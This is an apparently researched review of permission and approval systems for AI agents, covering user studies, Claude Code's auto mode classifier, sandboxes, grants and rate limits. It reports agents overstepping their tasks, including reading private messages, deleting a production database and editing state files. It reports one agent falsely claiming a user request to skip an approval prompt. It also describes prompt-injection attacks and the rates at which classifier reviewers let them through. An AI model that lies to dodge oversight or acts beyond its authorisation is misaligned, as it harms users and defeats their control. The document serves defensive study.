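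The 61% includes developers who often approved only one of the seven types of action without close review. The shares for individual types were lower, ranging from 21% of all developers for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Wu and colleagues note that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk.

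Reviewing code and reviewing actions seem to be separate habits. Developers can reread code later, but at an approval prompt they have to predict effects that may never appear in the code, often in the middle of other work. Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line displays of what changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

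Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't check their actions more closely. Wu and colleagues compared the autonomy developers allowed in 11 kinds of work with how they approved the seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who allowed more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Greater autonomy was not associated with using more safeguards either.

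Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that the better-informed developers may watch the agent at work instead of studying its requests. People who approve carelessly may also have more incidents to report, and a survey taken at one time can't show which came first. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review for six of the seven types of action.

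The survey's volunteers, recruited partly through social media and partly through a paid research panel, don't represent developers in general, and they reported their own behavior from memory. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast or failed other quality checks. They didn't ask which actions developers had approved in advance through their settings, so two people with the same habits may have been describing very different sets of prompts.

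### Reading without understanding

Even an attentive reader cannot tell from some prompts what a command will do. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt showed a command, such as `python3 setup.py`, but not its effects on files.

People may understand less than they think. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of the 115 respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, but almost half of the 18 people they interviewed described their understanding as partial or nonexistent. The two groups answered in different ways, so the figures aren't directly comparable, though it is easier to tick a box saying you understand something than to explain it. Even in the survey, 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed to be doing. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result, then watched the agent do something else.

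Without full information, people rely on rules of thumb. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and more than 80% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or had clearly limited access. Most (69.2%) were less willing to let it delete files. Many would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights (56.1%).

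These rules are sensible, but they work only if the prompt shows what kind of access the action involves. About a third of the respondents check the file named in a request, and a quarter focus on the command or its title. Those checks work for an email or an edit to one file, but not for a test command that reads a file its text never mentions, as in Wang's experiments.

Cryptocurrency users face a similar problem. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people misread trust boundaries, assumed they could reverse a transaction, and overlooked critical details on the confirmation screen. Telling people to read more carefully would achieve little with blind signing.

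The remedy for this failure is a better display, such as a clear list of recipients or a preview of which files will change. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers scored higher on comprehension questions when they saw an action's exact arguments. It is less certain whether previews of effects also improve people's decisions. Wu and colleagues list this as a hypothesis for future studies and note that a preview might only make people more confident.

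### Understanding without knowing whether the action fits the task

A person can read an accurate description, understand it and still allow something they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied this by having 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond those tasks such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

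Every prompt described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- One group approved or denied every action.
- In another, a model's fixed decisions let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.
- The third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category they chose "allow", "ask" or "never". Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

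| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action, after adjustment (95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model reviewer, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, partly because setting them took time.

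Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most overreaching actions came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about, and only 15 more ran automatically under "allow" rules. In the other two groups, people refused slightly more than half of the overreaching actions.

Participants chose "ask" in some cases because a category included both requested actions and overreach. Someone who never allowed spending, for example, would also have blocked the airport ride they had requested. But both actions that read private information were overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything participants had requested, and 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". Their choice is understandable because they couldn't have known this in advance.

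Yan can't say why people with rules approved more often. The prompts they saw depended on their rules, so the approval rates aren't directly comparable. The difference in prompts doesn't account for the weaker protection, though, because the share of overreach blocked includes every action, whether or not it led to a prompt. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among those recruited before that.

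People who approved everything averaged about 8 seconds per decision, based on total time divided by the number of prompts. People with rules averaged about 9 seconds per prompt, based on recorded decision time. That is long enough to read a short, plain description, so haste isn't an obvious explanation either. Having set the rules may have made people feel that the prompts were safer to approve, but the experiment didn't test this.

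Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan defines overreach as going beyond the assigned task, but people are free to extend a task when they find a suggestion useful. For example, all 31 participants in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, as did most people in the other groups. Without that call, the approval rates would be about 32%, 40% and 61%, in the order of the table.

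In the more troubling cases, people went against their own stated wishes. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle similar actions. In the rules group, 56 prompts for overreach matched an earlier answer of "never", and participants approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, or the specific request may have seemed more harmless than the general description. They may also have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts, since no real money or messages were at stake.

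Professional programmers also care whether an agent's actions fit the task. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupted their agents, 65% chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, 51% chose changes beyond what they had requested, and only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. But developers often notice such problems only while the agent is working. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

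To judge whether an action fits their original request, people need to see the two side by side, as on Hossain and colleagues' screen. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting, so that people can correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a series of requests that each look plausible.

### When one remedy works against another

A fuller prompt may help people understand an action, but it also gives them more to read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, and 57.9% wanted permanent records or audit logs. A system could address both findings by showing only the facts needed for the decision in the prompt and keeping the rest in a log that people can consult when something looks wrong.

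Supervising agents already takes a good deal of attention. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were also somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. The correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is perfect), and it doesn't show that the interruptions caused the approvals.

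Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but don't necessarily improve the remaining decisions. In Yan's study, participants with rules saw about seven fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they let more overreach through. They also felt no less in control than the other groups, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well an approval system protects them.

Refusals can fail as well. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. It may have, since refusing one command doesn't forbid every other way of doing the job. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach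 that needs the password.

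## Can a system ask less often and keep the guarantee?

A system can ask less often and still ensure that the action a person approved is the one that runs. But a person no longer decides on every consequential action, because a rule, a boundary or another model allows some of them instead. How much protection remains depends on which actions are allowed without a prompt and how well that rule, boundary or model screens them.

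### What products offer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 agent products as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and 14 let users write rules. Wang, Li and Tian found none that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that makers had learned to trust people more.

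That conclusion soon became outdated. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company had released a preview of Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, on March 24. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. If a downloaded project's settings file sets auto mode, Claude Code ignores both that setting and the user's own default and uses its built-in starting mode. Because the built-in mode is now auto mode, such a project could apparently cause a model to review actions for a user who had chosen manual mode.

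Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and a model reviewer they could not see or adjust. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed a permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex had a clear switch for its model reviewer, but the switch applied to every tool in the session.

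The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but it once created an email draft without asking. The browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". A label like this is worse than openly asking less often, because users can't tell which actions they have reviewed. The behavior may have changed, because Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

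### Prompting only for risky actions

The simplest way to ask less often is to sort actions by risk and prompt only for the dangerous ones. ASU, a gateway by Kodathala and colleagues, can require approval for a first-time recipient, an amount over a threshold or a destructive action. On harmless AgentDojo tasks, it averaged 0.75 prompts per task, and the agent completed all 97 tasks.

An action in the safe tier still passes through the mediator, but nobody sees a card for it, so the conditions on the prompt, such as an accurate card, don't protect it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated this trade-off with an approver who becomes more likely to say yes with each prompt in a session of ten tasks. Attacks succeeded at a rate of 0.35 when the system asked about everything and 0.62 when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees did slightly better than asking about everything,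 with a rate of 0.31.

But 0.25 of that 0.31 came from actions that the narrower policy allowed without asking. The policy had mostly replaced attacks that a tired person approves with attacks that nobody reviews. The ranking of the policies also changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't identify a best policy.

The agent is a poor choice for deciding which tier an action belongs to. ASU can ask more often when the agent acts on its own initiative, but it relies entirely on the agent to report this. In one scripted test, the agent avoided a prompt by falsely reporting that the user had asked it to save something to memory.

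A separate model can do the sorting. Yan's study of user-written rules included such a classifier, which reads each tool's name, description and list of arguments. Yan tested it on 100 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Its main label matched the human reviewers' label for 90.0% of the tools, but its full set of labels for what a tool can do matched for only 69.0%. When the classifier was unsure, the system asked the user, so the dangerous errors are those it makes with confidence. The classifier labels each tool once, without seeing the details of each call, so an email to a colleague and one to a stranger get the same label. The descriptions also come from whoever supplies the tool, who may have a reason to make it sound harmless.

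Some research systems do screen individual actions. Wang and colleagues report that one, RTBAS, prevented every targeted attack in its tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%, but that none of the 21 products had adopted the approach.

### Standing grants with limits

A standing grant gives up part of bind-to-execution, and ASU is designed to keep the loss small. When a user ticks "allow similar" on a card, the gateway builds the grant from the approved action and the phone signs it. The amount can vary up to a cap, and free text can vary up to a maximum length. Every other argument stays fixed, including recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses.

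A grant based on a payment of 20 to Ana could therefore cover a later payment of 15 to Ana but never a payment to Bo. The grant also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total, and it works only for one tool in one session. The formal proofs cover the recipient, the amount and the number of uses but not the free text, so a compromised agent with a grant for status emails to a manager could tell the manager almost anything.

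Whether such a grant helps depends on who gives it. In one scripted attack, the agent tries to use a grant for status emails to reach a new recipient. Kodathala and colleagues ran it with and without the "allow similar" option, against two simulated approvers:

| Simulated approver | Attack succeeded, no grant offered | Attack succeeded, grant offered |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but misses some differences | 0.20 | 0.00 |
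| Approves without reading 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Without a grant, the email to the new recipient appeared as an ordinary card, and the first approver sometimes missed the changed address. With a grant, the gateway presumably checked the address itself. The second approver did worse because one careless approval of a grant also allowed its later uses. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.70 means 14 successes instead of 6.

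The experiments don't show how many prompts these grants would save. The grants made no difference in the fatigue simulation because no AgentDojo task repeats a similar action.

Grants in everyday use are much broader. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as `python`, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is on, because they would let the agent's most powerful commands skip the reviewer, but it keeps narrower rules in force.

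Taking a permission back can also be difficult. Only two of the products that Wang and colleagues studied, Cursor and OpenClaw, offered a way to narrow permissions that had grown too wide. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way in the app to revoke access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but when they reopened an old session, it still had the permission.

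A system could also learn from a user's past decisions and stop asking when it can predict the answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about sharing data with agents and built a model to predict their choices. Wang and colleagues put its accuracy at 85.1%. However, accuracy alone is a poor measure of safety. If users approve 97% of prompts, as Claude Code's do, a predictor that always answers yes is right 97% of the time without stopping any action. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

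### Sandboxes: asking only at the edge

In a sandbox, an agent can act freely inside a boundary and asks for permission when it needs to cross it. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025, and its internal tests showed 84% fewer permission prompts, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry. This figure does not measure whether the sandbox reduced harm.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the boundary has to cover both files and the network. An agent with an open network connection can send out private keys it finds on the machine. If it can change any file, it can tamper with the sandbox and regain network access.

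Nobody sees the individual commands that run inside the boundary, so the display and binding conditions no longer apply to them. The system depends instead on total mediation, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't provide because it covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the built-in file tools, hooks and Model Context Protocol servers still run directly on the user's machine. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine would restrict those too.

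Even a complete boundary permits harm inside it. An agent that can write to the project can damage it, and one that can reach an approved website can send it any data the agent can read. A prompt at the boundary that names only the website doesn't show what data the agent will send. Someone who approves a connection to a code-hosting site so the agent can download a library may also have allowed an upload.

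The boundary can also be in the wrong place. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. Wang and colleagues trace this to sandbox settings that gave a development task write access to live systems. Tight settings have drawbacks too. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure each new capability and that work requiring the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

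### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode still requires a decision before each risky action, but a model makes it instead of the user. Anthropic's engineering post describes three tiers. File reads, searches and actions covered by a user's narrow rules run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them through version control. The model, a classifier, decides on everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

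The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

Both stages see the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, its descriptions of the calls and tool output. This is close to truthful rendering for a machine reader. The agent can't argue for its action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

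More than 20 default rules cover actions such as deleting data irreversibly, sending it to outsiders and skipping a required review. The classifier is supposed to distinguish a goal from permission for a particular step, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user again, or stops if no user is present.

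Anthropic reports these error rates:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for tidier proposed changes but hasn't mentioned overwriting the project's shared history.

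### Auto mode compared with people

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from its study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers had refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers had refused only six, so a person checking every command after auto mode would have caught few of its mistakes in that study. A person who rarely saw a prompt might do better, since the testers refused more often early in a session.

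The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes personally, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

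In tests by the outside firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no reviewer, so the result is weak evidence about the classifier. A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative because it inserted harmful actions directly into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's project.

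### When the request is vague

The first independent test of auto mode focused on how well it judges what the user has authorized, which Anthropic had identified as a weakness. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches or stored files, cancel jobs, or restart services. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". A fixed rule determined which items the user meant in each case, but the environment also contained similar items belonging to other people or other systems.

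The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% CI 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions the classifier checked, it allowed 64 of the 91 that went beyond the request (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 that did not (31.9%).

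The agent made the file edits when it couldn't find the usual command for a task. It edited the file that recorded the system's state, which in the test had the same effect as the command. On a real computing cluster, the list of jobs would normally be on the cluster, so editing a local file wouldn't cancel any of them. The 81.0% therefore probably overstates the problem for most projects, and the 70.3% is the fairer measure of the classifier. The gap is still real wherever a project folder contains files that control a live system.

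Ji and colleagues don't treat their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%. Almost every request in their stress test is ambiguous, while Anthropic's cases come from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues used another Claude model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April.

*Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode's decisions also depend on where an instruction appears. Its tests normally used the system prompt, the developer's background instructions, to make the agent propose a call. When the same instruction appeared as user input, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. A reviewer that follows the user's wishes should be more permissive in that case, but its judgment then depends on the user having actually written the input. Anthropic now intends the classifier to refuse some actions, such as sending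 code or secrets to outsiders, even when the user asks for them.

In the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier, 62.7% of the tasks with hidden harm ended in harm under auto mode. They ran the official program but replaced its classifier with an OpenAI model, so the figure measures auto mode's design with a different classifier.

### Fifteen models reading cards

Kodathala and colleagues tested language models as approvers in the opposite situation, where the user's request is specific. They gave 15 models from nine vendors the user's exact words and a request to approve one action. Of these approval requests, 23 were attacks and 11 were harmless but looked slightly suspicious. Each model judged every approval request four times with only the agent's narration and four times with ASU's card.

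| What the model read | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's narration | 30% | 0% |
| The trusted card | 98% | 16% |

Every model refused more attacks when it read the card than when it read the agent's narration. The highest refusal rate with the narration was 52%, and the lowest with the card was 90%. All 15 models approved the email with the hidden blind copy when they read the narration but refused it when they read the card.

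The narration contained no sign of some attacks, such as extra recipients and padded commands, so no reader could have caught them from it. Models already caught 96% of look-alike web addresses from the narration because it repeated the suspicious address. The hardest attacks to catch on the card replaced one plausible value with another, for example by swapping digits in an account number, and the models refused 88% of these.

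Most refusals of harmless requests resulted from how Kodathala and colleagues built the test. To avoid using real content, they filled messages with placeholders such as `<report placeholder>`. The card displayed this text and the narration didn't, so models refused on the grounds that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the refusal rate for harmless requests would be about 2%. The flaw can't explain the improvement on attacks, because the models would still have refused 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss.

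The two tests suggest that a model reviewer is good at noticing when an action differs from a clear request but poor at working out what an unclear request permits. An accurate card solves only the first problem. When a request is unclear, the system has to ask the user what they meant, ideally before the agent starts.

### What is lost when no person approves

Under Kodathala and colleagues' formal definition, an action may run only if the user approved it or signed a grant that covers it. A model's decision to accept an action is neither an approval nor a grant. Turning on auto mode resembles signing a grant for every action the classifier accepts, but nobody can list those actions in advance.

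The evidence also changes when a model allows a payment without asking the user. A log can record the model's decision, but there is no signature to show that a person approved the payment. If the payment was wrong, the user can truthfully say that they never saw it.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why better models won't fully replace people. First, some of what a user wants never appears in the conversation, so no reviewer can infer it. Second, an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer in the same way. Hiding the agent's prose and the tools' output from the reviewer makes this harder, but the reviewer must still read the tool calls, which can contain text that an attacker chose.

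Binding is the one requirement that a system can keep in full. The harness can tie a model's approval to a digest just as it would a person's. It needs to do this because a different action could still run after the model correctly approves one. Wang makes this point about tests that measure only whether a classifier's decisions are right.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backward for those who had carefully reviewed every action.

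### Limits on requests and totals

An attacker who controls the agent can also keep asking until the person gives in. Limiting requests reduces the number of prompts without weakening any of the conditions. ASU allows one open card per session and three per user, merges identical requests, accepts up to six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals.

In the test, the agent could make up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. Without limits, at least one always got past the simulated reader who sometimes misses differences. With limits, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the settings.

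A simple calculation shows why the limits don't help more. If a reader misses each harmful request with probability $p$, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ requests gets through is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, the probability that at least one request succeeds is 0.999 for thirty requests and 0.49 for three. Lowering the limit to one refusal would reduce this to 0.20, but a user who refused one harmless request would then have to unlock the agent before it could continue. The same arithmetic applies to a model reviewer that allows several attempts, although its misses on similar requests are unlikely to be independent.

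Many small actions can also add up to a large one. In another scripted attack, the agent makes ten payments of $50 to a known payee, each below the amount that requires approval. The attack always succeeded when the policy checked each payment separately, but never when Kodathala and colleagues added a limit on the total.

ASU's default limit is five actions or $200 in ten minutes, counted across everything the user's agents do except reading. A fifth $50 payment would bring the total to $250, so the gateway shows an approval card, and no standing grant can replace that approval. The gateway has to keep the count itself, because an agent could start a new session or leave out earlier payments.

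A limit over a short window, such as $200 in ten minutes, catches a burst of spending but still permits $1,200 an hour, so a company would also want a daily limit. Limits are harder to set for actions without a price, because a count of five deleted files is the same whether they were temporary files or the only five that matter.
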